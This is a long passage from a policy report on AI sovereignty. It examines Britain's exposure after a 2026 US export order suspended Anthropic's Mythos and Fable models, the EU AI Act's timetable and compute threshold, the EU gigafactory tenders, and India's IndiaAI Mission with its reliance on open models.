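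The computing programme is also exposed because Britain's new supercomputers run on American chips and foreign companies control most of its private data centres. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026) cites a mapping by the economist Maria Savona, who found that ten groups held about three-fifths of operating capacity. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew in April from Stargate UK, a data-centre project with a headline value of £30 billion, of which about £20 billion was only "potential". A data centre in Wales is of limited use in a crisis if its American tenant has to turn off the model running there.

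### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic had released its Mythos model in April to a small group of organisations, and most of those named were American. Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted these organisations to repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. Winter-Levy and colleagues recount that in early June it extended access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026) reports that the recipients included organisations in health care, communications, power and water. Anthropic then released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, to the public.

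On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Tech Policy Press, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told officials that a researcher had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without it. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

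The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two legal grounds for the order. The first is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the second is a regulation against exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

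Both grounds were weak. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access. The firm's lawyers knew of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. But a weak legal basis does little to protect foreign users, because a court case usually lasts much longer than the cut-off did.

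On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos. The partners that regained access were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners. Lutnick withdrew the Anthropic order on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic was then still working with the government to extend Mythos to international partners.

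| Users affected | Model | Period without it |
|---|---|---|
| The public everywhere, including in the United States | Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July |
| American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure | Mythos 5 | 12 to 26 June |
| Foreign organisations that Anthropic had admitted | Mythos 5 | 12 June into July |
| Everyone except about 20 partners | GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July (a delayed release) |

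The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers that had built Fable into their work and whose tools stopped without warning. The disruption was real but probably limited, because Fable had been on sale for only days and users could go back to an older Anthropic model or switch to a rival. Losing Mythos probably did more harm, since the organisations that had it were using it to look for weaknesses in hospitals' and power companies' systems.

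### London, Ottawa and Brussels

Downing Street spent the following days asking Washington for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source who saw "zero chance" of special treatment, and officials who thought any reversal would probably apply to all countries at once. Narayan said the episode was evidence that Britain needed "sovereign AI capability". Peter Kyle, the business secretary, wanted faster innovation at home.

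In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government's minister gave a calmer account. She said the AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release and the government had advised companies on the risks. When peers asked her to define sovereignty, she said it meant building technologies "that no one else can live without", not just controlling models, and cited the government's £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. Such technologies may give Britain influence in the 2030s, but they could not bring back a model in June 2026.

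The Commons science committee was blunter, writing in a report on 7 July that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies" (quoted in the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*, 2026). It wanted ministers to define sovereignty and decide which dependencies mattered most. The previous government had used a framework that sorted technologies into those Britain should own, those it should develop with others and those it need only be able to buy. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* reports that Labour had not mentioned the framework in any publication, and that Starmer had refused to list technologies needing investment because the list would reveal the country's weaknesses to enemies. According to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026),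 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, told MPs that China and Russia probably knew those weaknesses already, but that British start-ups needed the information.

The government has since changed its organisation more than its strategy. Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July, made Narayan the first AI minister in the Cabinet and broke up the science and technology department. Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026) reports that he created an AI Taskforce under Patrick Vallance, the former science minister. The clearest move towards British models came just before the change of prime minister. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records the department's top official telling MPs of £60 million for two university groups to develop them, though officials may have planned the funding before June.

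Complaints about the lack of a plan continued into the autumn. The government's own Council for Science and Technology warned that Britain could become a "high value AI customer" (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*). The trade body UKAI called the approach too fragmented and wanted a single plan in the Autumn Budget (Woollacott, 2026, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*). UKAI's members would benefit from public money for British AI, but the council and the MPs, who had less to gain, also wanted a clearer plan.

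Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, saw the problem differently. He compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and spoke of "model risk", the danger of running critical infrastructure on one provider. Using several providers would have worked against the order of 12 June, which applied to one company, but less well two weeks later, when OpenAI's newest models were also unavailable to most customers. Canada had launched its own strategy for wider business use of AI that same month, so Carney was also describing a weakness in his own plan.

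After weeks of negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos, the European Union received an offer in early June but lost it days later. An agreement with the company was of little use once the US government objected, so the Europeans turned to Washington. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes French president Emmanuel Macron leading G7 talks on how "trusted partners" might use the most advanced models. Britain had asked for an exemption for itself, whereas Macron wanted a rule covering several countries.

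### A recall or a favour?

Much of the evidence suggests that the June order was a clumsy safety recall. Americans lost access to the models too. City AM reported that officials had meant to make Anthropic withdraw the models while the government assessed them, not to punish Britain or Europe. Officials reversed the order in under three weeks, and the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards by then. The Trump administration had also been in dispute with Anthropic for months, so the episode may be a poor guide to how it would treat other companies.

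The other view is that access has become a political favour. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) argues that the White House now judges allies by how much they help the United States win the AI race, and treats frontier models as a means of influence. The best evidence for this is the partial reopening of access on 26 June. The letter of 12 June was so broad that Anthropic shut out Americans as well as foreigners, but when officials chose who should get Mythos back, they chose American organisations. The restriction on GPT-5.6 also makes it harder to explain the June restrictions as a result of the quarrel with Anthropic.

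Britain's experience does not neatly fit the second view, that Washington hands out access as a reward. As a close ally whose institute had tested both models, Britain should then have been among the first to get access. It got no special treatment, and the eventual reversal for Fable applied to every country. American officials seem to have paid little attention to allies either way. This is less sinister than a system of favours, but not much better for a country that relies on friendship to keep its access. An American policy change unrelated to Britain can remove a model from British hospitals within hours, and British ministers had no way to speed up its return.

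Another cut-off is most likely in the Carnegie grid's Chokepoint World. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect American restrictions there to become more aggressive, because national security agencies will want to limit models with far greater cyber and military abilities than Mythos. One sign would be a published rule listing the technical features that subject a model to control. Such a rule would be more predictable than a letter to one company, but would also make restrictions routine.

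### A longer cut-off, or access in tiers

If Washington withheld only the newest models for a year, British councils and schools would notice little, because their tools could run on older ones. Workers would still gain from training, and researchers would still have their supercomputers. Cyber defenders would be in trouble if criminals or hostile states had obtained something as good as the withheld models. Businesses would gradually lose ground, and would lose more if AI was improving quickly.

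In a tiered system, allied governments might keep access to the best models while the public lost it. Access would then be fairly secure for the British security services, and perhaps for hospitals and power companies, but not for ordinary firms, and ministers justified the Action Plan mainly by the economic growth those firms would bring. The government might readily accept such a deal because it would protect the uses ministers worry about most, even though it would mean abandoning the goal of adopting AI faster than any other G7 country.

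If American companies had to stop serving Britain altogether, officials would need to replace the models behind their note-takers and planning tools within days. The X-ray software would probably keep working where hospitals ran it on their own machines. A complete cutoff is the least likely case, because the companies would lose a large market and would lobby hard against it. But it would do the most damage, and the government could prepare for it at a fairly modest cost.

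### What the hedges would cost

A reserve of computing power is useful only if there is a model to run on it. Britain is spending £750 million on its next national supercomputer, in Edinburgh, but researchers will want to use all of it from the first day. To keep a reserve there, the government would have to leave part of the machine idle or be ready to push scientists off it in an emergency, and the chips would age in the meantime. It would be cheaper to copy the American plan, which seeks priority use of commercial computing power in a crisis, and write that priority into deals with data-centre companies. In July the Government Digital Service took a related step, asking cloud companies for at least two complete sets of data centres under British jurisdiction so that public services could move from one to the other.

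The US government cannot switch off an open-weight model running on a British server. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7* cites an Economist editorial arguing that no country can realistically build its own frontier AI, and that governments should instead keep a credible ability to switch to open models. But the best open models are Chinese, and Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer who advises the Alan Turing Institute, told the House of Lords that Britain should not rely on them. Running a Chinese model on British machines keeps the data in Britain, but testers cannot rule out hidden flaws, and the US government might object.

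Tarassenko proposed that the institute train a British model "for millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". That budget is believable for a model that writes minutes and answers questions about council services, but not for a rival to Mythos. He declared his interest in the proposal. Ministers have not adopted it, but the £60 million for university groups goes some way towards it.

The larger expense is keeping a replacement ready, with staff who have tested it on real work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI tools save a department £200 million a year, and that an open model kept in reserve for £10 million a year would preserve three-quarters of those savings during a cut-off. Without the reserve, an 18-day cut-off like the one in June would cost about £10 million. The reserve would save about £7 million of that, so one such episode a year would not justify the expense. A six-month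 cut-off would cost £100 million, of which the reserve would save £75 million, so it would pay for itself if the yearly chance of such a cut-off were above about 13%. The calculation leaves out the harm of a sudden failure, which would be greatest in hospitals and would strengthen the case for the reserve.

Contracts cost less but offer less protection. A department can require its supplier to give notice, return the department's data, refund its fees and build tools that work with a competitor's model, but it cannot require an American company to disobey an order from the US government.

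An access agreement with Washington would deal with that problem directly. G7 leaders raised the idea with Lutnick four days after the order, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026) reports that the council also wants trusted access to leading models. The most useful terms would be notice before a suspension, an exemption for named hospitals, utilities and security agencies, and permission to keep using a model already in service while officials investigate it. One inexpensive preparation would be to agree a register of verified British organisations in advance. Anthropic shut everyone out because it could not quickly tell who was foreign, so a register would remove one reason for a total shutdown.

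The political concessions would be greater. In 2024 the United States exempted Britain and Australia from most defence export licences under their AUKUS security pact. It did so nearly three years after they had announced the pact, and only once American officials had judged the two allies' export controls comparable to their own. A similar deal for AI would probably commit Britain to American rules on who may use the models, including rules aimed at China. Washington might also ask for unrelated concessions. Onwurah told MPs that a recent pharmaceutical agreement had won Britain exemptions from American tariffs but appeared to involve significant commitments on domestic policy. She argued that patients' needs should decide medicine prices.

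A president who can withdraw a model in an afternoon could suspend an exemption almost as quickly. An agreement would therefore protect Britain better against a hasty order like June's than against a settled American decision to keep the best models at home. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that middle powers would do better to negotiate as a bloc, because AI companies need these countries' trust as customers and an orderly market. Washington would also find it harder to break a promise to a dozen allies than a promise to one. But a joint agreement would take longer to reach, and Britain would have to give up hope of getting better terms than its neighbours.

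## The European Union: regulating and investing on a fixed timetable

The European Union relies on American models much as Britain does, but it also sets binding rules for a market of about 450 million people through its AI Act, in force since August 2024. The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 covers computing power, data and skills, and the Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 put about €1 billion towards getting industry and public services to use AI.

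On 3 June 2026, nine days before Washington cut off Anthropic's newest models, the European Commission proposed a package on technological sovereignty. In the Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe could not "afford to depend on others for the technologies that keep our hospitals running". The package has two proposed laws. One would support advanced chip design and manufacturing and limit permit procedures to 12 months, according to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026). The other, the Cloud and AI Development Act, was still a proposal in mid-November.

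The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) bases the case for the cloud law on European companies' share of their own cloud market, which fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, and on the over 70% held by three foreign companies. The Commission wants to triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Public bodies would have to buy cloud services that meet at least the lowest of four levels of protection against foreign control, and those whose work affects public order would need a higher level.

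Critics fault the law for opposite reasons. ICLE's *Europe's Sovereignty Stack* argues that Europe cannot realistically insulate itself from foreign chips and frontier models. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) expects the rules to be too weak to reduce the dominance of the big cloud providers.

EU officials assume that AI will change slowly enough for rules phased in over years to remain suitable, that they can recognise dangerous models by the amount of computation used to train them, and that foreign developers will accept European rules to reach European customers.

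### Rules phased in over years

The AI Act sorts most AI by its use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets duties for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and border control. General-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots, have their own rules. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved some of the dates when the Act's rules start to apply.

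| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the first of the postponed duties would have begun. The law firm Cobalt attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards, an unfinished system for checking products and unfinished Commission guidelines. Defenders of the change point out that it is narrow. National Law Review warns businesses not to mistake it for a broad pause, and the information page *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that legislators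 did not roll back any rules already in force and banned two more practices.

A late standard is evidence of how fast the EU moves, but not of how fast AI is moving. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the duties for recruitment software will start more than six and a half years later. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, and legislators had to add most of the rules on general-purpose models, which they could do because they were still negotiating the bill. If a surprise of the same size came in 2027, they would have to amend a finished law, and the omnibus took about eight months even though it mostly changed dates.

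The best defence of the timetable is that rules about how AI is used go out of date slowly. A bank that refuses someone a loan should be able to explain the decision whichever model it used, and that will be as true in 2028 as in 2021. If AI progress is slow, Europeans lose 16 months of protection because of the delay, and little else.

Fast progress would strain the Act's categories as well as its timetable. A recruitment program has one purpose, but a general agent might both run payroll and shortlist job applicants. An employer who uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can take on its provider's legal duties under the Act, and a small firm could do this without noticing. Officials would then need rules that take effect when AI reaches a certain capability instead of on a set date, and the Act has one rule of roughly this kind.

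### The compute threshold

The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). The count covers everything done to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. A developer whose model exceeds this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for severe risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

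Training compute is a sensible first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree first on what makes a model dangerous. When legislators settled on the figure in 2023, few models besides GPT-4 exceeded it.

Chinese developers soon showed how a strong model could stay under the threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations used in training as six times the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token, which is a word or part of a word) times the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek's R1 was V3 with a fairly small amount of further training, so it probably fell below the threshold too.

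Reasoning models add a problem that changing the threshold cannot solve, because they gain much of their ability after training. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that letting a model work a thousand times longer on a problem improves its performance as much as training it with ten times the compute. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations would then perform like one trained with 3 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold, but its legal count would not change. The count would also be the same whether a student spent ten cents on a question or a criminal group spent ten thousand euros.

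The threshold is only a presumption. The Commission can designate a smaller model if its capabilities match those of the largest ones, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It can also revise the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025 with advice from developers and others, calls for companies to test their models with techniques such as extra computation at the time of use. A reasoning model above the threshold should therefore be tested at close to full strength.

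The Commission also has enforcement powers. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models, and the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the omnibus expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement.

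These answers deal with most of the problem for the leading companies' best models, which are far above the 10²⁵ threshold and so already covered by the duties. They work less well for small, strong, open models. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ would have covered R1, but also many harmless models. Designation is more precise, but officials can use it only once they know what a model can do. DeepSeek published R1's weights on the day it announced the model, so a withdrawal order would have come too late.

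### Whether the market carries the rules

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad without a treaty. A company that wants European customers will follow the European rule everywhere if making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making two. The effect weakens when a company can easily sell different versions in different countries.

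Developers are unlikely to train a separate frontier model for Europe, so the testing they do to comply with EU rules also benefits users elsewhere. They can, however, easily switch off a feature for European users alone. EU rules about testing will therefore probably have effects abroad, while rules about data or product design will probably affect only Europe.

Events so far fit this fairly well. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code of practice in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta refused to sign. Some AI features have reached the EU late or not at all. Apple launched its AI features on American iPhones in October 2024 and on European ones the following April, and blamed the delay on the EU's competition law for digital platforms. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached most of the EU nearly three months after its American launch. Meta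 withheld some of its Llama models that handle images from the EU, and complained that European regulation was unpredictable.

These cases are weaker evidence against the AI Act than its critics suggest. Apple's complaint was about competition law, Meta's was largely about privacy, and most of the products eventually reached the EU. But a delay does more harm when AI improves faster, especially in cyber defence.

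The more serious cases in 2026, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos and the June cut-off, had nothing to do with European rules. The Commission can set conditions for models sold in Europe, but it cannot make companies sell them there. The size of the European market gives a company a reason to comply, but a government worried about cyberattacks may care little about a company's lost sales.

The United States is also putting growing pressure on the EU to weaken its digital laws, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The paper reports that some firms, mostly non-European, consider the cloud proposal discriminatory. If access to the best models came to depend on looser rules, market pressure would push Europe toward the rules the United States prefers.

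In that case, the Act would lose much less force than its reputation suggests. Its rules on hiring, lending and policing bind European employers, banks and police forces whatever model they use and wherever it was built. The rules on general-purpose models would weaken most, since they would apply only to the models companies still chose to offer in the EU.

### The gigafactories

The other half of the strategy is investment, and the largest item is a plan for up to seven AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running models. The table combines figures from the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) and from Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The first-phase sizes are estimates that assume Europe's largest existing AI site has about 25,000 accelerators (specialised AI chips).

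| | Medium sites (up to four) | Large sites (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in the first phase | about 25,000 | up to about 50,000 |
| Accelerators when complete | at least 75,000 | at least 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

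The Commission expects total investment of about €30 billion, of which up to €10 billion would come from the EU and its member states. Only about €1 billion of the EU's share is firm, because the rest depends on a budget starting in 2028 that governments have not yet agreed on.

The timetable has already slipped several times. Guidance from EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, gave February 2026 as the earliest opening date for the call for bids on AI gigafactories. The call opened on 30 July with a deadline of 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of bids is weak evidence of low interest, since bidders still had three weeks left and consortia tend to file late.

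In November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gave bidders for the medium sites until February so that governments could finish their budget procedures. Bidders for the large sites have until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). At least one bid for a large site looks real. It comes from a Spanish consortium that includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander and Telefónica.

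Winners would have to begin operating within 18 months of signing a contract. If they sign in the middle of 2027, the first phases should open by the end of 2028. The second phases depend on money from the next EU budget, so the sites are unlikely to reach full size much before 2030. A leading American laboratory will probably have replaced its best model several times by then.

Taxpayers are reasonably well protected if a gigafactory fails. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU promises to buy computing time worth up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, rather than pay for construction, and member states must at least match that amount. Private investors put up the money first, at least €4–5 billion per site, and have to find customers for the remaining capacity.

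The sites' operators need customers, and European demand may be too small at first, so the tender lets large global cloud companies become anchor customers. Their services may fall outside a site's sovereignty rules. Open Future points out that the sites were supposed to reduce these companies' dominance. The chips will also be largely American, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The sites would therefore protect Europe much less from a halt in chip exports than from a foreign cloud provider switching off a service.

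### What the sites would be worth

If the frontier has moved far ahead by 2028, a site with 25,000 or 50,000 accelerators will not train a model that competes with the best. It could still adapt models to European languages and industries and run them for many users. Consortia can buy hardware in either phase, so the second half of a site could contain chips that have not been designed yet. EuroHPC JU treats five years as the normal life of the equipment, so the first machines would need paying customers until about 2033.

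If open models turn out to be good enough, Europe will need a lot of computing power to run them, but will have less reason to concentrate it in a few places. Training a large model requires thousands of chips working closely together. Running one takes much less hardware, and the European Parliamentary Research Service notes that companies can do it on their own powerful servers. Ordinary data centres across the continent might then serve hospitals and factories just as well, and the cloud law's target of tripling capacity would matter more than the gigafactories. Open Future also objects that building gigafactories ahead of demand pushes European developers towards AI that needs them.

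The sites could be most useful if the best models are much better than the rest and hard to get. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about middle powers, recommends "compute for access" deals, in which a government helps foreign developers build data centres on its territory and gets guaranteed supply in return. A gigafactory with an American anchor tenant could be part of such a deal. The clause that Open Future considers a flaw in the scheme would then be one of its better features, though the US government could still order the deal overridden.

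### A jointly built frontier model

Selling computing time to many customers is different from building one model. The Cloud and AI Development Act would let the Commission recognise "frontier AI priority projects" and help allocate computing resources to them. Seven finished gigafactories would together have about 600,000 accelerators. If the EU and its members bought a third of that capacity and gave it all to a single project, the project would have about 200,000. Leicht estimates that a serious attempt at the frontier would need around three million Blackwell-class Nvidia chips.

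In an interview with Reed (2026), he estimated the cost at about $500 billion over four years, rising by about $100 billion with every six months of delay. He gave that figure in June, so by his estimate the cost is now closer to $600 billion. He envisions European countries paying it together with Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. At $500 billion, the yearly cost would be less than half a percent of their combined annual output.

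The argument for paying is that every other plan is a bet. A government that buys American models is betting that the US will keep allowing the sales, a bet that looked safer before June 2026. Other governments are betting that models will become a cheap commodity, or that companies that copy the leaders will continue to keep up. Leicht thinks a country could hedge enough of these bets to end up fine. But if it wants to be certain of having the most advanced AI, and the frontier matters as much as some people expect, he sees no substitute for owning a frontier model.

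He also thinks the project probably won't happen. Treasuries would be reluctant to fund it because the model has no obvious buyer and no clear way to earn back the investment. The level it would have to match would also keep rising, since the American data centres opening in 2026 are far larger than those behind today's leading models. The builders would need American chips and, at least at the start, American coding agents, which now do much of the work in frontier laboratories. Washington could withhold both, or retaliate by imposing tariffs or sharing less intelligence with Europe.

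This last objection is the hardest to answer, because a European frontier model would be most valuable if the United States became an unreliable supplier, which is also when it would be most likely to withhold the chips. Europe has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But using that leverage would slow production of the chips the project needs.

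The Austrian institute oiip disputes the need for such a project. It argues that states other than the United States and China can get strategically sufficient AI without building frontier models. It calls the pattern in which open models catch up with the frontier within months a "rubber band", though it describes this as an equaliser only "for now". Leicht replies that open models are usually a generation behind and that nobody has promised to keep releasing them. They disagree mainly about how much a lag of a few months matters, which depends on the use, as it does in Britain.

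A cheaper option lies between buying everything and building everything. Leicht would have governments sign supply deals with several foreign developers and keep a company such as France's Mistral, whose models trail the frontier, as a shared fallback for European allies. He worries that politicians protect national champions by making public servants use their products, and he mocks French officials who spend the first five minutes of a meeting trying to log in to an approved video service before giving up and telephoning. The fallback would need steady money from several governments during the years when better American models were on sale and nobody seemed to need it.

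## India: adopting AI built largely on open models

India's government has far less money for AI than the EU does, and its plans are mostly about getting people to use the technology. The IndiaAI Mission, launched in March 2024, has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, or a little over $1 billion, according to Digital India, a government website. In July 2026 the cabinet approved about twelve times as much for the chip industry, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026).

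Through the mission, start-ups and researchers can rent more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, for 65 rupees (about 70 US cents) an hour, according to PIB, the government's press office. Officials are also building a secure cluster of 3,000 newer chips for "sovereign and strategic applications", according to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that by August 2026 officials had approved 237 projects and about 9.3 million subsidised GPU hours, which the whole pool could supply in about ten days. That total may leave out chips reserved for companies building models, but it suggests that offering chips at low prices is easier than finding projects to use them.

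The government is also backing 20 proposals for Indian models. Sarvam AI, the best-known of the companies involved, has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it trained from scratch in India (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*). Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports that some of the mission's models beat leading frontier models on regional benchmarks, especially at understanding documents. This success is narrow, but it is in the kind of work the government most wants AI to do.

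### Cheap models, many users

A committee appointed by India's technology ministry wrote the Guidelines, which came out in November 2025. It advised against a separate AI law for now, preferring existing laws and voluntary measures. It wanted loans, tax rebates and ready-made AI tools for small businesses in trades such as textiles and food processing. It also wanted AI connected to India's public digital systems, such as Aadhaar for identity and UPI for payments. A farmer who cannot read English could then ask about a subsidy aloud, in her own language, on her phone.

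The government promoted the same ideas internationally at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) calls for affordable access to AI and "wide-scale diffusion of AI use cases", and recommends open-source applications where appropriate. The United States and China both endorsed it, which was easier because its initiatives are voluntary. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* reports 91 endorsers. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the summit also brought about $200 billion in investment pledges, far more than the mission's budget, though companies do not always carry out such pledges.

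These choices make most sense if good models become cheap and widely available and most of the value comes from using them. The committee encouraged small, "lightweight" models, and the government spread its support over 20 proposals rather than one. The committee mentioned that some experts expect AI to outperform people at research and creative work within a decade, and it responded mainly by asking for flexible rules and regular reviews.

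### The case for adoption first

Leicht and Ball argue that middle powers have functioning economies and bureaucracies for AI to transform, and they see no point in a country racing to build the best model when it was never going to win. In *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a February 2026 commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern argue that some military uses may need the fastest models, but that in manufacturing, health care and shipping a model close to the best is enough if people build it into their work. They were writing about Britain and Canada, but the argument suits India better in one respect, because a country with too few doctors gains a lot from even a mediocre diagnostic tool when many patients would otherwise get no diagnosis.

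Open models strengthen the argument, because they let a country adopt AI without a foreign company's permission. In the Tony Blair Institute's *Open source AI critical for middle powers global standing*, the institute's Guy Ward-Jackson calls open source a way to get "deployment without dependency".

Critics reply that a country that only builds applications remains a customer. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein warned that India risks permanent dependence unless it develops its own large models (Kanchwala, *India Risks Permanent Dependence On Foreign AI Tools*). Vivek Raghavan gave a similar warning in November, though he has an interest in the argument as a co-founder of Sarvam, which sells Indian models (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026). Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, describes a similar risk of dependence for countries that adopt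 AI too late. Once they badly need it, China could offer to build the infrastructure for them in return for political concessions, as it has done with roads and ports.

Leicht and Ball leave open how middle powers can secure lasting access to imported AI, and how they can support their citizens once AI moves income from workers to investors and from their own economies to the countries that build it. Both questions are harder for India than for Britain or Canada, because India earns much of its foreign income from work that AI can now do.

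### If good open models stop coming

India would keep every model its companies had already downloaded, so a telephone service that tells farmers about crop diseases in Marathi would work as well as before. *Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), an opinion article, put the best Chinese open models about eight months behind the leader in July. If that gap grew to three years, software companies and cyber defenders would suffer most, as they would in Britain. Indian model builders would also lose a source of methods to learn from. Chinese companies release models because it serves their interests, and since October Beijing has had a way to delay the releases.

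Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model would then be the obvious fallback. The mission's support for such models is therefore more useful as insurance than as an attempt to catch up, but it needs steady funding. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) reports that industry experts doubt cheap GPUs alone will close the capability gap. The committee wrote that the government would cover up to 25% of the first companies' computing costs, partly in exchange for shares, but an unnamed insider quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* put the subsidy at 100%.

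Chips may be a tighter limit than models. The pool contains about one GPU for every 38,000 Indians. As a made-up example, suppose that 100 million people talk to a voice assistant for ten minutes a day, that peak demand is twice the average, and that one GPU can handle 100 conversations at once. This one fairly simple service would need about 14,000 GPUs, more than a third of the pool. Private companies have chips too, but officials concede on the Digital India site that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", so open models would not protect India from a halt in chip exports.

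The committee listed disruption caused by "geopolitical instability" among the risks of AI, but none of its recommendations explains what India should do if that happens. The secure cluster would keep some sensitive government work going during such a disruption, but its 3,000 chips could meet only a small part of the needs of a country of more than 1.4 billion people.

### If Chinese models become unusable

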